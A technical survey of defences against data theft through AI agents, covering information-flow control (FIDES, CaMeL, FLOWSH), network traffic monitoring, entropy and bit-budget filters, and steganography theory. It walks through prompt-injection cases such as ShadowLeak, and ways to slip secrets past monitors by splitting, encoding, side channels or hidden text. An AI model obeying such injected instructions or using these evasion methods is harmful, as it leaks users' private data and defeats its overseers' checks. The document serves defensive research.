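Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is a cautious tracker that limits the damage by controlling what the model reads. It gives each piece of data a two-part label. One part marks the data as "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written it, and the other lists who may read it.

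When data is combined, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dana another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. In symbols, with T for trusted, U for untrusted and R for a set of readers:

(T, R₁) ⊔ (U, R₂) = (U, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The harness keeps one such label for the model's whole context and attaches it to every tool call the model writes. Before running a call, it can check two conditions:

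- **Trusted action:** the context is trusted, so no outsider influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who would receive the data may read it.

For tools that send data out, Microsoft's researchers usually require only one of the two conditions. This lets a user have the agent send a private file to someone new, as long as no untrusted content prompted it.

If the model read a web page directly, its context would become untrusted and stay that way. FIDES therefore stores the page in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send a question about the contents to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. If the model has to read the page itself, it can open the variable, but restrictions then apply.

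Suppose the operator of the assistant in the first section has labelled the API key as trusted and readable only by the user and the service it belongs to. FIDES would then handle the malicious page as follows:

1. The user asks for a summary. The context is trusted, with the user and the service as its only permitted readers.
2. The model asks for the page. The website is not a permitted reader, but the context is trusted, so the harness sends the request.
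3. The page arrives with the label "untrusted, readable by anyone". FIDES stores it in `#fetch_0`, and the label of the context does not change.
4. The model has the quarantined model summarise `#fetch_0`. The quarantined model reads the injected instruction, but it has neither the key nor a tool to send it with.
5. The harness shows the summary to the user.

Suppose the model opens `#fetch_0` in step 4 and follows the instruction. Its context is now untrusted, and the attacker's server is not a permitted reader. The request fails both conditions, so the harness blocks it.

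The harness decides whether to block a request based on what the model had read before writing it, without searching the address for the key. It would therefore block the plain version as well as those disguised with Base64 or encryption. It would also block a harmless request for another page on the same site.

Step 5 also needs care, because FIDES by default treats an answer to the user as harmless, and EchoLeak showed that an image address in an answer can send data out. If the quarantined model summarises a private email together with an attacker's email, it could write such an address. To prevent this, an operator would have to check answers the same way as tool calls, which Costa and colleagues allow for.

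### How CaMeL plans before it reads

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) also uses a quarantined model, but it fixes the agent's plan in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. One sample program has three steps:

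1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send a message to that address.

A malicious chat message can't add a fourth step, because the planning model never reads it. But the message could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before step 3, a policy function written for that step's tool checks these records and allows or denies the call. For example, it could refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

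The planning model has to write the program without seeing any results. The program can contain conditions and loops, but it can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list". FIDES can attempt such a task by opening the list, though the harness may block the actions that follow.

Two successors from 2026 extend CaMeL. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs, so it can reject an unsafe plan and prompt the model for a better one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL's design to multi-agent systems.

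### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and an attack designed with knowledge of the agent's tools. An unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. With variables but no policy checks, it still carried out 21, because the model could open untrusted text. With the checks on, no attack broke the policy, even when the agent had no variables. Variables restore some of the usefulness that the agent loses when the checks are on.

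| Harmless tasks completed | Unprotected agent | Policy checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks did little harm on the travel tasks, which needed few restricted tools, but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks failed by design because they told the agent to follow instructions in a file.

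The zero depends on how the researchers chose the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so they labeled a field untrusted if any of its attacks uses it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

CaMeL's results are similar. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its task completion rate at 67%. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, report that their agent completes more tasks than CaMeL. The agent writes programs in Haskell, and the language's type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that would break the policy.

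Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, acknowledge that such defences had lowered task completion by up to 30%, but they consider the comparison unfair because the unprotected agent acts without asking, whereas many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action. When they counted only AgentDojo tasks completed without approval, an ordinary agent that asks each time completed 24.3% with o3-mini, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1% by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. This is a good argument for using such defences at a company that would otherwise require approvals, but not at one that already lets its agents run unattended.

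PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack in WASP, a test for agents that use a web browser. Between 15% and 61% of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, but the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and Trampert, 2026) labels the individual elements of web pages, and no attack succeeded on its 28 linked test websites.

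### Following a secret through programs and files

An agent that can run code is harder to control, because a single command may open any number of files and contact any number of servers. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, extend the method to the shell, the text interface through which many agents run programs. FLOWSH does not try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in a sandbox and tracks what it reads:

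1. The command starts with the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and FLOWSH adds that file's label to the command's.
3. All network traffic passes through a proxy. Before forwarding a request, the proxy checks whether the command's current label permits that destination. If not, it holds the request back, and the agent can ask the user to approve another attempt.
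4. When the command ends, FLOWSH attaches the final label to its output and to every file it changed. The labels stay with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

This handles the case where the swap test failed, a program that encrypts the key with fresh randomness. The program has to read the key first, and every request it sends after that has the key's label, whatever the request contains.

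Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. Some attacks tried to steal data and others to overwrite protected files. They assumed that once the malicious text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injections or encodes data. Without protection, all 51 attack runs succeeded. With FLOWSH, none of 40 did.

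The lost usefulness was confined to one kind of task:

| Data the task needs | Completed without approvals | Completed with approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, some confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Some untrusted, all public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted, some confidential | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

Tasks in the last row involve private data and untrusted content, two of the three conditions in Willison's trifecta. FLOWSH protects these tasks by restricting the third, external communication. People most want agents for these tasks, which include answering email and comparing a private project with published work.

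Some of the restrictions arise because FLOWSH applies labels too broadly. It counts a file as read even if a command only opens it. If a command writes one file and then reads a secret, the written file gets the secret's label. It also gives each website a single label, even a site like GitHub that hosts material from millions of people.

Researchers have proposed ways to mark fewer outputs as secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) marks the whole context once the agent has read a secret record, then uses a language model to identify which outputs are safe to release. It reports very low leakage but notes that errors at this step could leak private data. Both methods depend on judging the content again, which may give an attacker's encoding another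 chance to avoid detection.

### When the secret decides what the agent does

A secret can also escape through an implicit flow, without being part of anything the agent sends. Suppose a CaMeL program reads the user's email and fetches a law firm's home page if any message mentions a lawsuit. The planning model wrote the address, so the address has a public label, and a policy that checks only the arguments would allow the request. Yet the request reveals one bit about the user's email to whoever runs the law firm's server.

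Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES prevents explicit flows, where private data enters what a tool sends, but not implicit ones. They argue that preventing both would be too restrictive, because the agent could take essentially no publicly visible action after using a tool that may read a secret. TaintDroid made the same compromise.

One bit may not matter much, but 120 such conditions could send the whole API key. FIDES has a related weakness. It can label a quarantined model's answer as a yes or no, and a policy may then let the planning model act on that answer freely. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but a series of questions could extract the key unless the policy also counts the questions.

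Tallam and Miller describe three side channels in CaMeL:

- **Loops:** a program that fetches a page as many times as a secret number reveals the number in the server's log. With the key divided into twelve ten-bit numbers, this would take about 6,000 requests on average.
- **Errors:** if a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, the failure reveals one bit.
- **Timing:** a program can wait for a number of seconds that depends on the secret.

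A proposed strict mode would block sensitive calls, or ask the user to approve them, inside any loop whose length depends on a secret. The program could treat errors as ordinary values, and padding could make operations take equally long. FIDES's guarantee also excludes timing and the length of network messages.

An attacker who controls only a web page would struggle to use these channels, because the page can't change CaMeL's program, but a backdoored planning model could write the necessary conditions and loops itself. CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planning model is trustworthy.

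FLOWSH's cautious marking helps stop implicit flows. Once a command has read both a secret and something untrusted, the proxy blocks every request to an outsider, even one for a harmless page. The block applies whether the secret appears in the request or only determined that the request was made. A tracker that marked less would block fewer harmless requests but let more implicit flows through. Under FLOWSH, the agent can still signal by choosing among destinations that the policy permits.

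### Blocked requests as alarms

Information-flow control is designed to prevent leaks, but it can also help a defender detect attempted theft, because the system can log each blocked request with the data's destination and label. In FLOWSH's tests, the first approval request was the attack itself in 39 of 45 attack runs. The 45 runs produced 56 requests in total, so about 80% of them were attacks.

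In normal use the share would be far lower, for the reason given in the first section. FLOWSH made 52 requests in 45 completed runs of harmless office tasks, so if one task in 1,000 were under attack, there would be about 1,150 harmless requests for every real one. FLOWSH made requests less often on a set of programming tasks, where 29 of 181 completed runs contained any, but even that would be far too many for a security team to review.

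The agent's user could review them instead, at roughly one per office task. Kim and colleagues assumed a reviewer who always decides correctly. They also cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Fewer prompts should help, but nobody has tested whether users would decide correctly.

Cai and colleagues used FIDES's rules as a detector in their 400 scenarios and counted 106 false alarms and 92 misses. The false alarms arose partly because FIDES flags flows that could have happened, while the benchmark counts only those that did. Forty of the misses came from four agent frameworks in which the detector never raised an alarm, which looks more like a problem with how the labels were set up than a failure to follow them. Other misses occurred because the labels disappeared when a session ended. FLOWSH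 avoids this by storing the labels with the files.

If the labels permit a leak, no log will record it. By default, FIDES treats the operator's instructions as trusted and public. If the API key were among them and nobody changed the label, the harness would let the agent send it to anyone. *SPA* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with a separate policy for each tool, whose guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete.

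FLOWSH's tests treated package repositories as trusted sources, so the malicious code in the Nx package would probably have counted as trusted. A malicious tool such as postmark-mcp falls outside FIDES's threat model, which assumes that tools work as described.

A larger gap comes from the rule that lets an agent send data anywhere as long as its context is trusted. A backdoored model or an agent that breaks its instructions may never read anything untrusted, so the rule would let it send a secret to anyone. Kim and colleagues point out that an operator can remove this exception and allow secrets to go only to permitted readers. FLOWSH would then catch such agents too, but it would also interrupt users who want to share something with a new person. Kim and colleagues expect more approval requests and fewer tasks completed without help, but they did not measure either effect.

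## What can monitoring of network traffic catch?

Unlike systems such as FLOWSH, a network monitor does not depend on correct labels or trustworthy tools. It can inspect every request that passes through it, including those a malicious tool makes on its own. But some requests never reach the monitor, and it has to classify the others by their appearance.

### With and without decryption

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted between the program that sends it and the server that receives it. To read the contents, a company can route its traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts each request, reads it and forwards it to the destination over a new connection. Programs accept the proxy if the company has installed the proxy's certificate on its machines.

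| Information | Without decryption | With decryption at a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The server's numerical address and usually its name | The full web address |
| Domain lookups | The names, unless the lookups are encrypted too | The same |
| Size and timing | Approximate size, exact timing | Exact size and timing |
| Labels, values, messages and files | Nothing | Everything, unless the sender encrypted it separately |

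Decrypting network traffic helps detect data sent through a relay. In SearchLeak, which used Bing as the relay, the full web address sent to Bing contained the attacker's address and the stolen data, because Bing needed both to fetch the image.

A monitor can infer some of what an agent is doing without decrypting its traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that timing and volume alone were enough to distinguish different agent behaviours. Recognising misuse is harder. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks, three of which involved misuse such as attacking a deliberately vulnerable website. They tested 13 existing traffic classifiers, and all were more than 90% accurate. However, 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4%, the same as one of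 the 13. Seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

Four of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested caught nearly every attack on a website, which produces a burst of unusual connections. The same four caught none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, which looked like ordinary programming. Data leaked in a single web address would probably be at least as hard to recognise, since it adds only one request of normal size. Li and colleagues did not test data theft. They also hid the destination addresses from the classifiers, though a real monitor would rely heavily on them.

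### Requests that never cross the customer's network

An agent's requests do not always start on the user's machine. In Li and colleagues' recordings, Claude Code fetched web pages directly, and a local monitor could record the resulting domain lookups and downloads. But its web searches ran on the model provider's servers, so for those searches the local network carried only the traffic between Claude Code and the provider.

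With ChatGPT's Deep Research, all the browsing happens on OpenAI's servers. The agent spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if the user allows it, their email, and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how an attacker could use it to steal data:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email about a company restructuring. Its text, which can be invisible to a human reader, tells the assistant to look up an employee on a certain website.
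2. The victim asks Deep Research to investigate the day's emails.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email and finds the employee's name and home address in another one.
4. It encodes both in Base64, adds them to the web address and opens it from OpenAI's servers.

The victim's company would have seen an employee using ChatGPT. Its proxy could decrypt that conversation, but the conversation did not include the request to the attacker's site. Monitoring software on the employee's computer would have missed the request for the same reason. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) likewise says that such software cannot detect agents that run entirely in the cloud.

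The encoding made the attack reliable. In earlier attempts, the agent sometimes opened the attacker's site but would not put personal data in the address. It did so once the email presented Base64 encoding as a security measure. Radware believes the software carrying out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. The attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report.

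Radware sells protection for agents, so it has a reason to stress the limits of ordinary network defences. Still, a company cannot monitor requests that never cross its network. Only the agent's provider can inspect those requests as they leave, unless it gives customers a log of the addresses the agent opens or lets them route the agent's browsing through their own proxy.

### Searching the content

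If a monitor can read the requests, the simplest check is to look for text formatted like a secret. Many companies issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, which makes them easy to recognise. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) presents a tool with 134 such formats and 52 further rules that apply only when a company's name appears nearby. In a test on 198 values taken from code that real websites send to browsers, the tool found 79.8% of the secrets, and 86.8% of its alarms were correct.

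Those figures come from web pages and may not hold for agents' requests. The benchmark also counts 40 identifiers as correct detections, although they are not secret by themselves. Another 37 values were encrypted, and recovering them depended on a key in the same code, which a thief would not normally send with the data.

A format check misses a key once an agent encodes it. It also misses private data that has no fixed format, such as a home address or the subject of an email. It raises false alarms when a harmless identifier resembles a key, or when an agent sends a real key to the service it belongs to.

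A monitor that knows the secret can decode the traffic and search for it. This rarely flags harmless traffic, because a random string almost never decodes to the company's actual key. It works on any encoding that somebody anticipated, even one applied several times, but an attacker can easily choose another, as Rahman and Kim's guard showed. Even Base64 needs some care because it encodes three bytes at a time, so the same key can produce different characters depending on how much text comes before it.

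*Caught in the Act(ivation)* tested text searches on encoded leaks in models' answers, not in tool calls, so its results are only a rough guide here. Searching for the secret had an AUC of 0.73, allowing approximate matches raised this to 0.80, and comparing meanings reached 0.90. The false-positive rates were between 8% and 11%, which is thousands of times too high for a company with a million requests a day and few leaks (*Caught in the Act(ivation)*).

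The third kind of check looks for text that is too irregular to be ordinary language. Its usual measure is the Shannon entropy of the characters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text that consists of character i. A string that repeats one character scores 0 bits per character. A string of n different characters scores log₂ n, the highest possible score for its length. Lan and colleagues tried a filter that blocks any value longer than ten characters with a score above 4.0. Gorijala uses a default threshold of 3.5, in combination with other rules.

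| Text in a web address | Score |
|---|---|
| `KEY-12345` | 3.17 |
| The same key, encrypted: `ec59bb75a23d8579e4` | 3.46 |
| The same key in Base64: `S0VZLTEyMzQ1` | 3.58 |
| The example key in *Silent Egress*: `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` | 3.85 |
| `quiet+vegetarian+restaurants+with+parking+near+the+oslo+ferry+dock` | 4.04 |

A threshold of 4.0 would block the restaurant search and let every version of the keys through. Lowering it to 3.5 would catch the Base64 version but still block the search and miss the encrypted key.

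Short strings score low because they can't contain many different characters. A string of 16 characters or fewer can't score above 4.0, and neither can hexadecimal text of any length, because it uses only 16 symbols. An attacker could therefore encrypt a whole file, write it in hexadecimal and get it past this filter.

The check works better on long keys written with a larger alphabet. Lan and colleagues put typical API keys at 4.5 to 5.5. However, many harmless session numbers and tracking codes are just as random. Gorijala's tool ignores the hashes in style sheets, certain public keys and hexadecimal strings with no sign of cryptography nearby. These exceptions are necessary, but an attacker who knows them can make stolen data look like one of them.

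### Warnings to the model and filters on its requests

In *Silent Egress*, a February 2026 study by Lan and colleagues, a check on the agent's visible answer would have missed 95% of the leaks. The study also compared other defences, with 30 runs for each, against the simplest version of the attack, in which a page contained a request for the whole secret at once.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
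|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Block on words such as "secret" or "token" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Block on high-entropy values | 0% | Not tested, as the agent never tried |
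| All of these | 0% | Not tested, as the agent never tried |

Lan and colleagues conclude that network controls are more reliable than warnings to the model. That seems right, because a filter works the same way whether or not the model has been fooled. But the zeros in their results are weaker evidence for particular filters than they appear to be.

The allowlist was almost certain to work because the researchers chose an attacker domain that was not on it. The block on suspicious addresses rejects any path containing "collect", and the attack's example address used the path `/collect`, which an attacker could rename. The word filter also had an easy test, because the example key contains "SECRET" and "API_KEY", which real keys normally do not. That filter also blocks "auth", so it would presumably reject any address containing the word "author". The researchers did not measure how much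 harmless traffic each filter would block.

The entropy filter's result is the hardest to interpret. A filter that acts after the model has written a request should not affect how often the model tries to send one, yet attempts fell from 100% to 0%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when a monitor is active, but their description of the filter does not say that the model was told about it. If the test used the example key, which scores 3.85, the filter would have let it through anyway.

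These results come from one small model, simple attack pages and a secret placed directly in the context. The researchers did not test leaks through domain lookups or timing. With 30 runs, the difference between 66.7% and 56.7% could easily be chance, and a filter that stopped every attempt might still fail up to 10% of the time.

When the page contained instructions to send the secret in four pieces, at least one request reached the attacker in 77% of runs, compared with 99% when the instructions were to send everything at once. The first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of the runs that split the secret and 96.7% of those that didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that splitting makes a leak harder to detect.

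The study's measurement has a problem. It counts any fragment as sensitive data, so the share of runs with sensitive data in the first three requests cannot be lower than the share with it in the first request, but the study reports 15.8% for the first three. It also doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived. Its illustration splits a 20-character key into four pieces of four characters, which omits the last four characters. The study shows that a small model often attempts this method, but not how often the attacker gets a usable key.

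### A key in ten pieces

To see why splitting works, suppose an agent has a 40-character key drawn at random from a 64-character alphabet. The key contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits. The agent sends it to one server in ten requests, each with an address such as `/status?v=Qx7T`.

A format check finds nothing because no request contains a string with the length of a key. Searching for the complete key also fails, with or without decoding. A search for four-character fragments would produce many chance matches in harmless traffic. Each piece has only four characters, so its entropy score is at most log₂ 4 = 2, lower than that of most English words. Each request carries only 24 bits and looks harmless on its own.

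The monitor can detect the leak by adding up how much each destination receives during a session. If it blocks any request that would take the total above 100 bits, four pieces get through, containing 96 bits. The attacker then has 16 characters of the key and lacks the other 24, which contain 144 bits, far too many to guess. With a limit of 220 bits, nine pieces would get through, leaving the attacker only four characters to guess. Those four have about 17 million possible combinations, which a computer can try quickly if it can check them offline.

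The monitor could also join the pieces and search the result for the key, which works if the agent sends them in order and in plain text. Adding up bits works regardless of order or encoding.

An attacker can respond by sending each piece to a different domain, so the monitor also needs a combined total for all unfamiliar destinations. The attacker could also spread the pieces over several days, or send them through a relay such as Bing, where the total would include everything else the company sends there. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests with one another and limiting the number per session, but they tested neither measure.

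*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a total in bits for each destination and counts up to 6 bits for every Base64 character. At that rate, a harmless attachment adds as much to the total as a stolen file of the same size.

In a small test of 50 artificial conversations, the running total of estimated leakage in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* caught slow leaks that checks on single answers missed. The estimate for one answer cannot exceed 4.09 bits, so a complete key sent in one answer would add little to the total. The paper's system relies on its other detectors for that case.

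### Counting only what the monitor could not predict

A fair total should not charge for data that the agent had no choice about. Most of an ordinary web request repeats earlier requests or comes from a link the server supplied, so it can't contain a secret. Borders and Prakash (2009), in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, proposed measuring what remains. A patent application on the technique, Borders (2009), in *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, describes how the monitor calculates the charge for each request:

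1. It compares the request's technical details, such as the browser version, with those of earlier requests and charges only for changes.
2. It collects the links on every page the server has sent. It also runs the scripts on those pages, since many links exist only after a script has created them.
3. If the request matches one of these links, it charges 2 bits for the group the link belongs to, and log₂ n bits for the choice among the n links in that group.
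4. If the match is only approximate, it adds the size of the changes needed to turn the expected address into the actual one.
5. It adds a charge for timing, because a sender can encode data in the gaps between requests. The charge is 6 bits if the last request was at most three seconds ago and more after a longer gap.

The monitor would count 2 + 10 + 6 = 18 bits if an agent chose one of 1,024 links two seconds after its previous request, however long the address is. Ten of those bits are for the choice of link, so the monitor would count a leak that Agrigento missed, in which an app chooses among values from a server.

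Borders tested the method on 507,505 requests made by ten people over a month. The average request was 980 bytes, but the monitor counted only 15.8 of those bytes as unpredictable. A general compression program, which also exploits repetition, reduced the average request to 132 bytes. A 100-kilobyte leak was hidden by the normal variation in a day's traffic but stood out clearly once the predictable part was removed.

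Some of the remaining data counted as a possible leak came from random numbers, which many sites put into web addresses to force a fresh download. The monitor can't distinguish a random number from an encrypted secret, so it has to count both in full. Borders suggests having a trusted server supply the random numbers, much as Agrigento controlled the randomness in phone apps.

Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, applied the same idea to domain lookups. For each computer and each registered domain, they collected a day's lookups and compressed the names, record types and times between lookups. They used the compressed size to estimate how much information the lookups could contain. They reasoned that this estimate could not be too low, because a program could restore the original lookups from the compressed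 version. In tests with four kinds of hidden message, one of which used only timing, the estimate was 5% to 11% too high.

The compression method does not depend on recognising an encoding, which helps because harmless lookups can look very suspicious. Antivirus, backup and music services all used long, unreadable names. On one day at a research laboratory, more than 76,000 lookups had names of at least 100 characters. An alarm based only on the total length of the names would have produced 200 times as many alerts as the compression method.

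Paxson and colleagues analysed 230 billion lookups and confirmed 59 domains that people were using to pass hidden traffic. Two of these were at the same laboratory, where staff had set them up to get free internet access from Wi-Fi hotspots. With a limit of 4 kilobytes per computer and domain each day, analysts at sites like this, which handle millions of lookups a day, would have had only one or two new domains a week to investigate. This workload depends partly on having a list of domains that analysts have already cleared, so the first week takes more work.

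But a 4-kilobyte limit is meant for stolen documents. The 40-character key fits into 30 bytes, so an agent could send dozens of keys to one domain every day without triggering an alarm. At one site, lowering the limit to 256 bytes would have raised the number of domains analysts had to check from two a week to about 100, and several keys would still have fit under the limit. If the same trend continued down to 30 bytes, the analysts would have to check roughly 1,800 domains a week. Like the per-destination total, the method also fails if the attacker spreads the data over many domains.

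### Agents write their own requests

The method suits an agent that mainly follows links. When it opens a search result, the address comes from outside, so the agent reveals little beyond which result it chose. In the *Silent Egress* attack, the malicious page supplied most of the address, but the monitor could not have predicted the key at the end and would count all of it as information the agent revealed.

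Agents also compose much of what they send, including search queries, emails and code. Borders' monitor counts the full size of any text that a user types into a blog comment, and he expected email to be harder than web browsing because so much of it is free text. The restaurant search above has 66 characters, or 528 bits at eight bits each, which is more than twice as many bits as the 40-character key holds. A limit low enough to protect the key would therefore block the search.

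A language model could predict the agent's requests better. It could read the user's task and the pages the agent had received, then calculate the probability P of each request. The request would count as −log₂ P bits, so one with a one-in-1,024 chance would count as 10 bits. Ordinary English might count as about one bit per character this way, while a random Base64 character would still count as about six. The predicting model must not have the secret in its context, or it might predict the leak and count too few bits for it.

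Even at one bit per character, the restaurant search would count as about 66 bits, and four such searches would total more bits than the key. An honest agent could easily make that many. Monitoring would show that the searches could contain 240 bits of hidden data, but not whether they did.

An agent that follows links would also reach a small limit quickly. At 18 bits per link, it could open only five pages on one site without exceeding a 100-bit limit. A proxy that delays requests by a random amount would reduce the bits counted for timing, but not those counted for the choice of links. The runs recorded by Li and colleagues averaged about 89 connections. If only the 6 bits for timing were counted for each connection, the total across all destinations would still be more than 500 bits.

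As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured how much unpredictable information agents send during normal work. Metere tested his monitor against 15 data-hiding methods he had implemented himself, which shows how well it disrupts those methods but not how much of its allowance an honest agent would use. Recordings like Li and colleagues' would be a good starting point for measuring this, since they pair network traffic with logs of what the agent was doing.

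Until someone makes those measurements, such limits look more useful against bulk theft than against the theft of a single key. At 4 kilobytes a day, a one-megabyte customer list would take about eight months to send to one domain.

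## Can a secret hidden in ordinary-looking text be detected?

A detector has to distinguish an agent's ordinary searches and emails from those that hide data. In theory, a sender can make this impossible for anyone who sees only the text. Few attackers of AI agents could hide data that well, though, and a defender can often examine more than the text.

### The warden's problem

Researchers often describe steganography using two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who are planning an escape. A warden, Eve, reads every letter between them and will separate them if she suspects a hidden message. When an AI agent leaks data, Alice is whatever writes the text, Bob is the attacker and Eve is the detector.

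Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats Eve's task as a statistical test. She has to decide whether a letter is ordinary text or contains a message. How well she can do depends on the relative entropy between the two kinds of text:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

The sum runs over every possible text x. P_C(x) is the probability that Alice writes x when she is not hiding a message, and P_S(x) is the probability that she writes it when she is. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Cachin calls a method perfectly secure when its relative entropy is zero.

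For example, suppose an agent normally writes "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20% of the time. An attacker has it write "large" for every 1 in an encrypted key and "big" for every 0. Encrypted data contains about as many ones as zeros, so each word now appears half the time. The relative entropy of one choice is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

Eve learns little from one choice. But hiding a 120-bit key takes 120 choices, and "large" will appear about 60 times instead of 24. If she raises an alarm whenever it appears more than 40 times, she will be wrong about one time in 5,000, whether or not the text contains a message. Cachin shows that, in general, for a fixed false-positive rate, Eve's chance of missing a message shrinks exponentially with the number of independent choices, at a rate set by the relative entropy.

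If the relative entropy is zero, every text is exactly as likely to be produced with a hidden message as without one. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary texts will also flag 1% of texts with hidden messages, so it does no better than flagging texts at random. A larger model or more training data can't help, because there is no statistical difference to detect.

In the example, the agent would have to keep writing "large" 20% of the time. Each choice could then convey at most 0.72 bits instead of one, so sending the key would take at least 167 choices. The agent would also have to preserve the normal probabilities of every other word and combination of words.

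### What perfect hiding requires

To hide a secret undetectably, the sender generally has to know exactly how likely each text would normally be, and the receiver needs a secret key that the defender doesn't have. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for human writing, but the software that runs a language model calculates the model's own probabilities for every token.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a joint probability distribution that pairs encrypted messages with texts while leaving the overall probabilities of both unchanged. Among perfectly secure methods, those whose couplings have the lowest entropy convey the most information. In tests with GPT-2, the measured relative entropy was about the size of the computer's rounding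 errors.

This result has practical limits. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method gets some bits wrong and needs too much computation to be practical with a full vocabulary. Rounding may also leave traces. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on detecting "provably secure" methods by the effects of finite numerical precision.

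Hiding a message undetectably doesn't always require exact knowledge of the source that produces the ordinary text. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure method for unknown sources in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones, but shows that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable. The method probably wouldn't be practical for an agent's prose, because the prose depends on too much earlier text.

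The attackers described so far differ in how well they could meet these conditions.

| What hides the data | Could the text match ordinary text exactly? | What else a defender could examine |
|---|---|---|
| A model misled by a web page | Probably not, since models can't reliably choose words at exact rates | The page's instructions, which are in the context |
| A model trained to leak | Probably not, since training changes its word choices | The model's activations |
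| A program the agent runs | Only if the program can use a copy of the model | The program |
| Corrupted software that picks the model's tokens | Yes | The tokens it should have picked, given the random seed |

*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) describes two attackers who can manipulate individual tokens. One has corrupted the software that picks the tokens, and the other intercepts the model's answers and has a copy of the model. Both agree on a code with the receiver in advance.

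Rinberg and colleagues recompute the tokens, which can expose corrupted software even if the secret is perfectly hidden, because the defender uses the seed as well as the text.

Cachin warns that the theory's reliability depends on how accurately it describes ordinary text. An encrypted message is perfectly hidden among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Random-looking strings are normal in web addresses, however, so an encrypted message could go unnoticed there.

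### Detectors that read only the text

A common text-only test is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words in a text low probabilities. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ pᵢ)

Random characters usually have high perplexity. A fluent paragraph whose sentences spell out a key with their first letters may not.

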